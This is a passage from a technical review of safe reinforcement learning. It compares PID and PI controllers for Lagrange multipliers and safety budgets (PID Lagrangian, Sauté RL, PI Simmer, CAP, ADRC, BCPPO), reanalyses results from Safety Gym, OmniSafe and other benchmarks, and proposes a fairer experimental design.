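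A large multiplier also makes the policy updates larger, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. The weight on reward becomes $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the weight on cost $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 9$ reward has a tenth of the total weight.

OmniSafe includes this controller, but its documented formula differs from its code. The formula adds the three terms to the previous multiplier, which would integrate the error twice. The code computes the multiplier afresh from the three terms, as Stooke and colleagues do. It also smooths the proportional and derivative terms. The setting `penalty_max` caps the multiplier only when two normalisation options are both off. It never caps the stored integral, which can therefore wind up while the multiplier is at its cap.

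### What the Safety Gym experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO. With integral control alone and $K_I = 0.01$, a four-legged robot's cost oscillated on a button-pressing task at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding proportional control with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations.

On a harder navigation task with a limit of 50, they varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1 and four runs per setting. They plotted each setting's final return against its total violation, the amount by which the mean cost exceeded the limit, summed over training. Settings with a proportional term achieved a combination of high return and fairly low violation that no purely integral setting matched. Proportional control also made the choice of $K_I$ less critical, because it reduced total violation on all four tasks they examined this way whenever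 $K_I$ was below 0.1.

A very high $K_I$ removed the oscillations without any proportional term but lowered the return. If $K_I$ is 0.1 and the cost is 100 above the limit, a single update raises the multiplier by 10 and the weight on cost from zero to 91 percent. In the experiment with this gain, the weight swung between its extremes, so the agent alternated between learning almost only from reward and almost only from cost. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward in every update.

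Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the button task and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. A slow approach is useful when an operator wants time to step in.

The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the penalty multiplier must be 10 times larger too, so the old gains are 10 times too small. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning curves on a simple navigation task were then nearly identical across a 100-fold range of reward scales.

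Not every comparison favours PID control. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and an ordinary Lagrangian method based on TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. On a car navigation task, the PID version had a lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th-percentile cost, 83 against 64. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the extra terms add settings to tune.

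### Later theory for PI control of a multiplier

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain the effect of the proportional term by looking at single updates. Without smoothing, and while the multiplier is above zero, their PI controller changes it by

$$\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_t = \kappa_i\, e_t + \kappa_p\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

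where $e_t$ is the excess over the limit. Suppose the excess falls from 15 to 7 and $\kappa_i$ is 0.01. The ordinary update raises the multiplier by 0.07. With $\kappa_p = 0.005$ the rise is only 0.03, and with $\kappa_p = 0.05$ the multiplier falls by 0.33, although the cost is still above the limit. If the excess instead grows from 7 to 15, the larger gain raises the multiplier by 0.55, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary update.

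Momentum, a common way to speed up gradient methods, instead raises the multiplier more strongly while the violation is shrinking. This may be why momentum methods overshot in the experiments.

The proportional term amplifies noise. When Sohrabi and colleagues trained classifiers under fairness constraints, the multipliers were unstable without smoothing. With heavy smoothing of the proportional term, the controller reduced violations faster than the ordinary update and reached a training accuracy of 92.4 percent instead of 89. In a test that limited the size of image classifiers, raising the gain $\kappa_p$ reduced the overshoot at first, but too high a gain left the constraint unmet. None of their experiments used reinforcement learning, where a changing policy also changes the data.

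*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) connects PI control to the augmented Lagrangian method, an older method that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of model weights if their settings match. For inequality constraints, such as a cost limit, they have the same stable solutions. PI control therefore converges at a geometric rate once it is close enough to a solution, given suitable gains and some regularity conditions. A larger proportional gain damps oscillations, but too large a gain can slow convergence.

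The equivalence requires exactly one gradient step on the model for each update of the multiplier. PPO usually takes many steps on each batch, and its cost estimates are noisy, so the theorem doesn't cover PID Lagrangian as people normally run it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit squared penalty when there are several steps per multiplier update.

### CAP: a penalty for uncertainty

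Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the controller on a different penalty. Their agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, so an action that the model predicts to be safe may be unsafe in reality. CAP adds $\kappa\, u(s,a)$ to the predicted cost of each action, where $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in state $s$. After each episode it updates the scale:

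$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \kappa_t + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Ma, Bastani and colleagues call this a PI controller, but the rule only accumulates the error, so it is integral control.

CAP's penalty is close to a budget controller in its effect. Requiring the predicted cost plus the penalty to stay within $d$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \;\le\; d - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t\Big]$$

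under the learned model. An agent that explores unfamiliar territory gets a stricter budget, and the budget loosens by itself as the model improves. This gives a strict start without a schedule, but only to an agent that has a model and a usable measure of its uncertainty.

For problems with finitely many states, Ma, Bastani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large penalty keeps every policy during training safe with high probability. Because that penalty can be so strict that no policy satisfies the constraint, they tune its scale. The proof does not cover the tuned version, but in 100 random grid worlds it had no violations, while every fixed scale they tried had some.

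On HalfCheetah, a running task with a cost limit of 152, CAP trained for 100 episodes and broke the limit in an average of 1.7. PPO-Lagrangian reached a similar return after 1,000 episodes, of which 108 broke the limit. Much of CAP's advantage comes from learning a model, which reduces the data it needs. The comparison with fixed scales better isolates the controller's effect. Low scales left many violations, and the highest prevented the agent from learning the task. On a car-racing task where any skid broke the limit, CAP still broke it in about 93 of 200 episodes.

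### ADRC Lagrangian

Recent methods change the multiplier's controller in different ways. The January 2026 method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which combines the disturbance estimate and the moving reference described earlier. If the agent's cost is initially steady at $C_0$, the reference is

$$r(t) = d + (C_0 - d)\,(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t} .$$

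With a starting cost of 60, a limit of 25 and $c_r = 0.1$, the reference is about 51 at time 10, 32 at time 30 and 26 at time 50.

The full rule for the multiplier, before clipping, is

$$\lambda = (k_{ap} + \omega_o k_{ad})(J_c - r) + (k_{ad} + \omega_o)(\dot J_c - \dot r) + \omega_o k_{ap}\!\int (J_c - r)\,dt - \ddot r .$$

If the reference is constant, only proportional, integral and derivative terms remain, so the disturbance estimate amounts to a particular choice of PID gains. The method adds to PID Lagrangian a moving reference and a way to choose $\omega_o$ during training from the measured costs, which reduces the tuning needed.

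The experiments added the method to four learning algorithms in OmniSafe. The table gives the percentage of violations during training.

| Algorithm | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.4 | 42.2 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 44.8 | 29.1 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 52.4 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC had fewer violations in every pair, though the reduction was small for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. The PPO results on RacecarGoal varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs.

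An ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal suggests that the moving reference greatly reduces violations. The violation rate was 33.1 percent for the full method, 65.4 percent without the moving reference and 79.3 percent for PID. However, at the fastest reference speed tested, the full method did barely better than the version without a moving reference.

### BCPPO

BCPPO, the August 2026 method of Hou and colleagues, combines the PID controller with anti-windup described earlier with a second signal. It trains five networks to predict future cost and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree, because disagreement often indicates too little data. The policy update uses the combined score

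$$\mathrm{norm}(A_r) - \lambda\;\mathrm{norm}\big(A_c + \beta_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_c\big),$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ estimate how an action changes future reward and cost relative to the average action, norm rescales each part to the same spread, and $\sigma_c$ is the disagreement. With the default settings, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 0.002.

Its controller adds all three PID terms to the previous multiplier, so the terms change roles, as they do in PI Simmer, and the "derivative" term provides the damping. Gains from PID Lagrangian therefore can't be copied into this controller.

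Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, with five seeds each, for 175 runs of a million steps each. They replaced the tasks' usual costs with a small charge for large actions and an occasional spike. No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower worst-case cost than BCPPO on any task. On the box-pushing task, BCPPO had the highest return (0.72) and the lowest worst-case cost (0.198 per step). On the hopping robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,498 and a worst-case cost of 0.099, compared with 773 and 0.013 for BCPPO.

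These results are weak evidence about the controller by itself, because the baselines differ from BCPPO in other ways. The disagreement penalty also disappears whenever the multiplier is zero, and on the Ant task the multiplier was positive in 0.1 percent of updates.

### Structural Dual Adaptation

The November 2026 method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does without accumulated errors. It solves a small optimisation problem after each batch and uses the solution as the multiplier. When that solution lies between zero and the cap of 10, it satisfies

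$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(\bar c + m(\lambda) - d\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the batch's mean cost, and $m(\lambda)$ is a mean weighted towards episodes with high reward after the penalty. If these episodes also have high costs, the penalty rises early, before the policy shifts further towards them.

Suppose every episode has the same cost, the budget is 25 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. The method therefore has a safety margin, since it starts penalizing cost before the cost reaches the budget. A convergence proof for finitely many states requires the product of the policy's sensitivity to the multiplier and the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy to be below 1.

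On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images, this was the only method whose mean cost met the budget in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. PID Lagrangian exceeded the budget in nine of them, but never by more than about 5 percent. Counting how often a method meets the budget therefore favours methods that aim below it. The new method still did much better on some tasks. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, for example, it had a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, compared with 9.0 at a cost of 49.8 for PID Lagrangian.

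On the Ant running task, the share of updates above the limit fell from 38.7 percent with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 percent, even though the multiplier changed by over ten times as much per update. Large changes to the multiplier are thus not harmful if they come at the right time. A variant that always began penalising at half the budget exceeded the limit in 24.8 percent of updates, so the early start explains only part of the improvement.

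### How the two levers differ

In a Lagrangian method, the agent maximises $J_r - \lambda J_c + \lambda d$. The last term does not depend on the policy, so a new budget leaves the learning gradient unchanged until the multiplier $\lambda$ responds. If the budget falls from 25 to 20 and $K_I$ is 0.01, the multiplier gains an extra 0.05 per update. A proportional gain of 0.1 adds 0.5 at once. Only the safety state can affect the policy sooner, because it gives the policy the new budget as an input at the start of the next episode.

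Sauté PPO has no multiplier. Lowering its budget brings penalties earlier in each episode, so the change affects the next batch of training data. Sauté PPO is also the natural choice when every episode must stay within the limit, since a multiplier on the mean cost cannot enforce that.

| | Moving the budget | Moving the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the objective | Where the limit lies | How much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of cost |
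| First effect on learning | Next batch with Sauté PPO; after the multiplier responds with a Lagrangian method | Next policy update |
| Needs from the agent | The safety state as an input, and a task it can do at every budget used | Estimates of reward and cost that stay valid when their weights change |
| Gains depend on reward scale | No | Yes, unless the algorithm rescales the gradients |
| If the limit is out of reach | The budget falls to its floor | The multiplier climbs to its cap, and reward loses influence |

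Stooke and colleagues predict reward and cost with separate networks, so a change in the multiplier does not make either prediction out of date.

Controlling either the penalty or the budget fails badly when the agent cannot meet the limit. If the cost can't fall below 35 and the limit is 25, a multiplier with $K_I = 0.01$ rises by at least 0.1 per update. After 1,000 updates it is about 100 and reward has only 1 percent of the weight, so the agent may stop doing its task while still exceeding the limit.

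For an average limit, controlling the multiplier is the simpler first choice because it needs no schedule or extra policy input. Moving the budget makes sense if training must be safer than the final limit requires.

### Moving both

A designer can also use both controllers, with PI Simmer setting the budget in an outer loop and a PID controller adjusting the multiplier in an inner one. Two experiments come close to this. Sootla and colleagues combined a rising budget schedule with PID Lagrangian on Safety Gym, and ADRC Lagrangian lowers its reference while a controller adjusts the multiplier. In both cases the limit followed a preset path regardless of later costs, so neither experiment tests two feedback loops at once. The reasoning below therefore relies on a toy model.

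Suppose the inner loop closes a fraction $p$ of the gap between cost and budget in each epoch, and the outer loop has only a proportional term with gain $K$ and a scheduled reference $r$:

$$C_{k+1} = C_k + p\,(d_k - C_k), \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + K\,(r - C_k).$$

Solutions of the form $z^k$ must satisfy $z^2 - (2-p)z + 1 - p + pK = 0$. The roots are real, and the loops don't oscillate, when

$$K \le \frac{p}{4} .$$

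The next table shows what happens when the cost and the budget both start at 10 and the reference is 15.

| Inner speed $p$ | Outer gain $K$ | Highest cost | Epochs until the cost stays within 0.5 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | No overshoot | About 215 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | No overshoot | About 77 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.0 | About 48 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 17.6 | About 234 |

In the last row, the outer loop is faster than the inner one. The cost barely moves at first, so the controller keeps raising the budget, which reaches about 23 before the cost catches up. The cost then overshoots, the controller cuts the budget too far, and the cycle repeats with smaller swings.

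When the inner and outer loops run at the same speed, the cost overshoots only slightly in this model and settles sooner than with a slower outer loop. Equal speeds are riskier in real training, because measurements are noisy, the policy takes time to adapt, and the inner loop may oscillate by itself. If the budget reacts to those oscillations at about the same speed, it can reinforce them. It is safer to let the policy adapt fastest, the multiplier more slowly and the budget slowest. This order also fits existing convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods, which, as Stooke and colleagues note, rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

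To find $p$, the designer can hold the budget constant until the cost settles, then change the budget once and measure how quickly the cost follows. With $K = 0.01$, the inner loop should close at least 4 percent of the gap between the cost and the budget per epoch. PI Simmer's pendulum gains with a ten-error sum act roughly like $K = 0.06$, so the inner loop should close at least 24 percent. If it is slower than that, the designer can lower the outer gains or update the budget only once every several epochs.

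The outer controller should also account for the inner one's limits. A further budget cut can't increase the penalty when the multiplier is at its cap and the cost is still above the budget, and a higher budget can't reduce the penalty when the multiplier is at zero and the cost is below the budget. These budget changes don't affect what the agent learns, except possibly through the safety state, and they have to be reversed before the budget has any influence again. Halting budget changes in that direction until the multiplier leaves its limit would prevent this form of windup.

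## Measuring the effect on reward and safety

A budget controller can affect how well the finished agent does its task, how safe it is, and how much harm it does while learning. These effects need separate measures: final return, final cost, and the cost or number of violations during training. PI Simmer is mainly meant to reduce violations during training, but most published tables give only the final return and cost.

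### Why the measures can disagree

Test results alone can understate how much a looser safety budget increases crashes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports final return, test crashes and training crashes for agents that control a simulated train. In one setting with a safety budget of 0.001, the agents averaged 0.3 crashes during training and none in tests, with a return of 9.4. With a budget of 0.1, the return rose to 10.2, and average crashes rose to 124 during training but only 0.7 in tests.

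Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measure violations during training by the average amount above the limit. For $N$ equally spaced measurements of the mean episode cost $C_k$, their measure is

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{N d} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(0,\; C_k - d) .$$

A cumulative violation of 0.5 means that the agent's cost exceeded the limit by half the budget on average. The metric equals the sum that PI Simmer's outer problem minimises, divided by $Nd$, where $d$ is the target budget. On a task that restricts a humanoid robot's speed, all four measured methods met the limit of 25 at the end of training, but three of them had exceeded it earlier in training. One of the three, P3O, had a cumulative violation above 1.

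Methods can also rank differently by how often they exceed the budget than by how large their violations are. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its budget in 18 percent of episodes on the Ant running task and another in 36 percent. The average excess per episode was about 2.2 for both, because the first method's violations were twice as large.

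For Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues report the cost rate, which is the total safety cost divided by the number of training steps. Safe epochs therefore offset unsafe ones. If the limit is 25, an agent whose mean cost alternates between 15 and 35 has the same cost rate as an agent whose cost is always 25, even though the first agent exceeds the limit in half of all epochs. Cumulative violation is 0.2 for the alternating agent and zero for the steady one.

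Even cumulative violation can miss unsafe episodes if $C_k$ is a mean. The robot with two routes has zero cumulative violation, although a quarter of its episodes have a safety cost of 100. Checking a limit that must hold with probability one requires counting the individual episodes that exceed it.

### The price of a tighter limit

A stricter budget usually lowers the best return an agent can achieve. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) measured this effect on two problems in which a program chooses a ready-made controller before each episode. In the first, it chooses one of six controllers to bring a simulated drone to a height of one metre. The loss is the tracking error, and the safety cost is how far the drone rises above the target height. In the second, it chooses one of eight thermostat schedules for a building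 each day. The loss is energy use, and the safety cost is discomfort, measured as degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by hours.

For each budget, the table lists the lowest average loss that any choice of controllers can achieve. The multiplier is proportional to how much this loss would fall if the budget were slightly larger.

| Problem | Budget | Lowest loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
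| Drone | 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 30 degree-hours per day | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Building | 10 degree-hours per day | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 2 degree-hours per day | 0.127 | 0.34 |

Tightening the drone's budget from 2 to 1.75 cm raises the loss at a rate of 0.034 per centimetre. From 1.75 to 0.5 cm, the average rate is 0.134, about four times as high. The tightest budget is close to 0.44 cm, the smallest average overshoot that the six controllers can achieve, which leaves the program almost no room to reduce the tracking error. The building's tightest budget is far above its minimum of about 0.01, and the building's multiplier rises much less.

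When the budget limits average cost, this pattern arises because a program can mix the best policies for two budgets equally, which gives it the average of their losses at the average of their costs. The lowest loss for a budget halfway between the two therefore can't be higher than that average, so each further cut of the same size raises the loss by at least as much as the one before.

These are the smallest possible losses, and a learning agent may lose more. But Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it. In *HASARD* (2025), tighter limits also lowered PPO-Lagrangian's reward.

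With a rising budget schedule, the agent gives up the most reward early in training. That may not matter in a simulator, but it does if a robot has to do useful work while it learns. A comparison of final returns should also report final costs, because an agent that finishes training with a stricter budget will tend to have a lower return even if it has learned equally well.

### PI Simmer on the pendulum

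Sootla and colleagues tested PI Simmer directly only on the swing-up pendulum, with a limit that had to hold with probability one. They compared PI Simmer and Q Simmer with Sauté PPO at a fixed budget, so all three used the same underlying learning algorithm. They recorded the number of episodes that broke the limit, the return, and how the budget changed.

PI Simmer had markedly fewer violating episodes than the fixed-budget agent. There was still an initial burst of violations, but both adaptive rules kept the number low afterward.

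Sootla and colleagues report the results only as curves, with no table of totals or final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. They also do not describe how the returns compared, or say whether a violation means exceeding the current training budget or the target. If they counted violations against the current budget, PI Simmer's count includes episodes that would have been safe under the target, and its advantage is larger than the curves suggest.

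The experiment had no agent that followed the same schedule without feedback. The results therefore support combining a strict start with a controller, but don't show how much each contributed. A fixed stepwise schedule might have reduced violations just as much.

A second pendulum experiment, with a limit on average cost, tested a rising budget schedule without the controller. Lagrangian PPO with the schedule had fewer violations over the whole run than the version with only the safety state, but the two had fairly similar violation rates at the looser budget of 35. This suggests that the schedule helped mostly while the budget was still low.

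### The staircase on Safety Gym

The best-documented results come from six Safety Gym tasks. Sootla and colleagues compared the PID Lagrangian method at a fixed budget of 25 with a version that added the safety state and raised the budget from 10 to 25 in preset steps. No PI controller adjusted the budget in either version.

They ran each version with five random seeds and computed means and standard deviations over the last 15 epochs. The last two columns of the table show the cost rate as cost per 1,000-step episode, averaged over all of training.

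| Task | Return, staircase | Return, fixed | Final cost, staircase | Final cost, fixed | Training cost, staircase | Training cost, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.24 ± 0.81 | 26.23 ± 0.22 | 24.64 ± 2.72 | 25.55 ± 3.62 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.36 ± 0.93 | 10.50 ± 1.10 | 24.37 ± 2.81 | 23.98 ± 3.73 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.27 ± 3.45 | 10.50 ± 4.41 | 25.93 ± 3.58 | 23.55 ± 4.59 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
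| CarGoal1 | 23.97 ± 2.43 | 27.46 ± 2.35 | 25.31 ± 2.67 | 22.68 ± 3.77 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.93 ± 0.64 | 1.09 ± 0.83 | 25.95 ± 5.39 | 24.98 ± 6.53 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 8.01 ± 0.64 | 6.74 ± 1.11 | 17.60 ± 5.48 | 19.41 ± 6.10 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

The staircase lowered the training cost on every task, by 22 to 30 percent. The final costs were higher with the staircase than with the fixed budget on four of the six tasks, and they exceeded 25 on three tasks, compared with one for the fixed budget. These differences were all smaller than the standard deviations, so the final policies were about equally safe. Sootla and colleagues say that the staircase generally lowered safety costs as well, which may be true of the learning curves but is not true of the final costs.

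The returns don't clearly favour either version. The staircase agent's return was 13 percent lower on CarGoal1 and 19 percent higher on CarPush1. If the standard deviations describe differences between the five runs, these gaps are about 2.3 and 2.2 standard errors. A single gap of that size would be suggestive, but with six tasks, one or two could easily arise by chance. Returns also varied widely between seeds on PointPush1, where some reached about 15 and others only about 5.

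There is also a confounding factor. Sootla and colleagues tuned the multiplier's proportional gain separately for the two versions. The gains were the same on both Button tasks and PointPush1, but differed on the other three:

| Task | Gain, staircase | Gain, fixed | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5 | 1 | −0.99 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −3.49 |
| CarPush1 | 1 | 0.1 | +1.27 |

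These are the three largest differences in return. Where the gains were equal, the returns differed by less than 0.9. The gaps on CarGoal1 and CarPush1 may therefore come partly from the multiplier's controller rather than the budget schedule.

The gap on CarGoal1 may also be due to the staircase agent's shorter time at the target budget. If both versions trained for 800 epochs, the fixed-budget agent had all 800 to learn to use a budget of 25, while the staircase agent had only 200. Longer training at the final budget might have closed the gap, but it would have required more data.

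### Where the lower training cost comes from

The average training costs are close to the average budgets, which they would equal if the agent always used exactly its budget. The average budget is 25 for the fixed version. For the staircase, it depends on how long each stage lasts and when the run ends.

Each stage lasted 200 epochs of equal length, but Sootla and colleagues do not state the total number of epochs. For a run of $N$ epochs that reaches the last stage, the average budget is

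$$\bar d = \frac{200\,(10 + 15 + 20) + 25\,(N - 600)}{N} = 25 - \frac{6000}{N} .$$

An 800-epoch run has four equal stages and an average budget of 17.5. A 1,000-epoch run would have an average budget of 19.0, which is higher than any of the measured training costs. The measurements therefore fit a run of about 800 epochs, the length of the pendulum runs in the same paper.

With that length, the staircase should lower the training cost by 30 percent even if it has no effect on how well the agent learns to be safe. It lowered the cost by 28 to 30 percent on five tasks and by 22 percent on PointPush1, where the fixed-budget agent's cost was below its budget. On PointGoal1, the staircase agent's training cost was 0.2 above its average budget, and the fixed-budget agent's was 0.1 above. On CarGoal1, they were 0.3 and 0.5 above. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from the lower average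 budget.

The reduction is still real, amounting to about 315,000 fewer unsafe steps over 800 epochs of PointGoal1. But a fixed budget of 17.5 would prevent about as many. The staircase's advantage over this simpler approach is that the finished agent can use the full budget of 25.

The cost rate is also a poor test of Sootla and colleagues' hypothesis that a strict start reduces the initial burst. A burst of 100 units above the budget for eight epochs raises the average over 800 epochs by only one unit, so moderate changes in the burst would be hard to distinguish from small differences in later training. A lower rate also doesn't prove that the agent exceeded the target less often. If the fixed agent's cost were always exactly 25 and the staircase agent's cost always equaled its current budget, neither would ever exceed the target, yet their cost rates would differ by 30 percent.

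### OmniSafe's benchmark

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for a version of Simmer in which a controller adjusts the budget. The benchmark covers 14 tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. Six of the tasks restrict a robot's speed, and the other eight involve navigation. The natural comparisons are between PPOSaute and PPOSimmerPID, and between TRPOSaute and TRPOSimmerPID, because Simmer adds a changing budget to the same kind of learner.

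| Count over 14 tasks | PPO pair | TRPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simmer has the higher return | 10 | 10 |
| Simmer has the lower final cost | 11 | 8 |
| Simmer's mean cost is within 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Sauté's mean cost is within 25 | 12 | 11 |

These counts favour Simmer slightly. If two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, one or the other would win at least 10 of 14 comparisons about 18 percent of the time. The PPO version of Simmer also exceeded the limit on two more tasks than Sauté, even though it usually had the lower cost.

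The size of the differences matters more than the number of wins. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost, with their spreads.

| Task | PPOSaute | PPOSimmerPID | TRPOSaute | TRPOSimmerPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d speed | 2,411 ± 241 / 18.9 ± 2.4 | 3,188 ± 33 / 17.1 ± 0.5 | 2,549 ± 892 / 13.2 ± 6.1 | 3,157 ± 31 / 17.1 ± 0.5 |
| Ant speed | 2,979 ± 94 / 16.8 ± 0.9 | 2,945 ± 61 / 16.2 ± 0.7 | 2,508 ± 64 / 8.0 ± 0.4 | 3,019 ± 66 / 16.5 ± 0.2 |
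| Humanoid speed | 6,401 ± 32 / 17.1 ± 2.4 | 6,402 ± 58 / 11.1 ± 5.4 | 5,759 ± 76 / 15.8 ± 1.4 | 6,411 ± 44 / 13.0 ± 2.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 7.12 ± 5.41 / 21.7 ± 29.1 | 8.45 ± 7.16 / 19.0 ± 25.6 | 16.67 ± 10.57 / 23.6 ± 26.4 | 15.08 ± 13.41 / 23.2 ± 19.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 7.06 ± 5.85 / 20.0 ± 21.9 | 8.30 ± 6.03 / 25.3 ± 31.9 | 16.18 ± 9.55 / 29.9 ± 26.7 | 11.64 ± 8.46 / 30.0 ± 27.7 |
| CarButton2 | −1.89 ± 1.86 / 47.3 ± 28.9 | −1.31 ± 0.93 / 52.3 ± 20.0 | −2.60 ± 0.40 / 74.6 ± 85.0 | −0.99 ± 0.63 / 20.4 ± 12.8 |

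The strongest result is on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where PPOSimmerPID had a much higher return at a slightly lower cost, and both varied little. On Humanoid, TRPOSimmerPID also had a higher return and a lower cost. On Ant, TRPOSimmerPID had a higher return but twice the cost. Both costs were well within the limit, so it made better use of the budget, but this result is not evidence that it is safer.

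The navigation tasks provide much weaker evidence. On CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, the spreads are many times larger than most of the differences between the paired methods. TRPOSimmerPID had a higher return than TRPOSaute only on the four Button tasks, where Sauté and Simmer both had negative returns, so the higher return only means that the method failed less badly. TRPOSaute had the higher return on all four Goal tasks.

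The same benchmark includes a simpler method that ends an episode early for safety reasons. On all eight navigation tasks, its PPO and TRPO versions had higher mean returns than the corresponding versions of Simmer and kept mean costs at or below 25. PPOSimmerPID had the higher return on all six speed tasks. Early termination requires a way to stop the robot, which is easy in a simulator but may require a person or a separate safety system in the real world.

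The benchmark table also doesn't list the starting and upper budgets that OmniSafe's Simmer runs used. The runs may have been too short for a slow schedule, since a run of 10 million steps would end before the Safety Gym staircase reached its second stage. OmniSafe's controller has no reference schedule, so the results don't test the published update.

The table gives final return and cost but omits violations during training, so it can't show whether Simmer achieved its main purpose. The benchmark page has training curves that let a reader inspect the early epochs, but it doesn't summarise the curves as totals.

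### Simmer in recent comparisons

There are few independent tests of PI Simmer. Recent benchmark papers tend to include Sauté PPO as a baseline but not Simmer. *CRAX*, which has seven safe-learning baselines, follows this pattern, as do *HASARD* and *ProSh* (2025), which introduces a method for blocking risky actions and compares it with five baselines. Yu and colleagues cite Simmer's improvements in safe exploration as related work.

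PI Simmer builds on Sauté PPO, so results for Sauté PPO are indirect evidence of how PI Simmer might perform, but they conflict. *ProSh* used OmniSafe's implementation of Sauté PPO on six tasks and found that in most cases it was the only algorithm that was safe during training. In *CRAX*, a new implementation met the limit in only a quarter of the combinations of task and difficulty, and on most tasks it behaved much like PPO without a limit. The tasks in *CRAX* are harder than the originals, and the implementations differ, so either could explain the conflict. A budget controller can do little if the learner's behavior doesn't respond to the budget, and results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

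### A fair test

A fair test has to separate the effect of a lower average budget from the effects of a gradual schedule and of feedback. Five versions of the same agent would do this, all with the safety state and the same learning settings and number of training steps. In an 800-epoch run, each would train at the target of 25 for the last 200 epochs, so the final policies would have equal time to adapt to it.

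| Version | Budget in the first 600 epochs | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant target | 25 | The baseline without a strict start |
| Single jump | 15 | The effect of a lower average budget |
| Fixed staircase | 10, 15 and 20, for 200 epochs each | The effect of raising the budget gradually |
| PI Simmer | Set by the controller, with the staircase as reference | The published method |
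| Replay | The budgets from a PI Simmer run with another seed | The effect of reacting to the agent's own costs |

The single jump and the fixed staircase both have an average budget of 17.5 over the whole run. If they have the same number of violations, the gradual rise adds nothing to safety during training. PI Simmer's average budget depends on the agent's costs, so it isn't known in advance. Replaying its recorded budgets with a new agent gives a comparison run with the same sequence of budgets, and therefore the same average. Only PI Simmer's budget responds to the agent it is training, so if PI Simmer has fewer violations than the replay, the feedback is useful.

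The test should count violations against the target, whatever the training budget was at the time. For $M$ training episodes with costs $C_i$, two useful measures are

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[C_i > 25], \qquad X = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max(0,\; C_i - 25) .$$

$V$ is the share of episodes that break the limit, and $X$ is the average excess over the limit. Safe episodes can't cancel unsafe ones in either measure. For the robot with two routes, $V$ is 0.25 and $X$ is 18.75, although its mean cost equals the limit. Reporting $V$ and $X$ separately for the first 50 epochs would show whether a strict start reduces the initial burst. The final return and cost should come from separate test episodes at a budget of 25.

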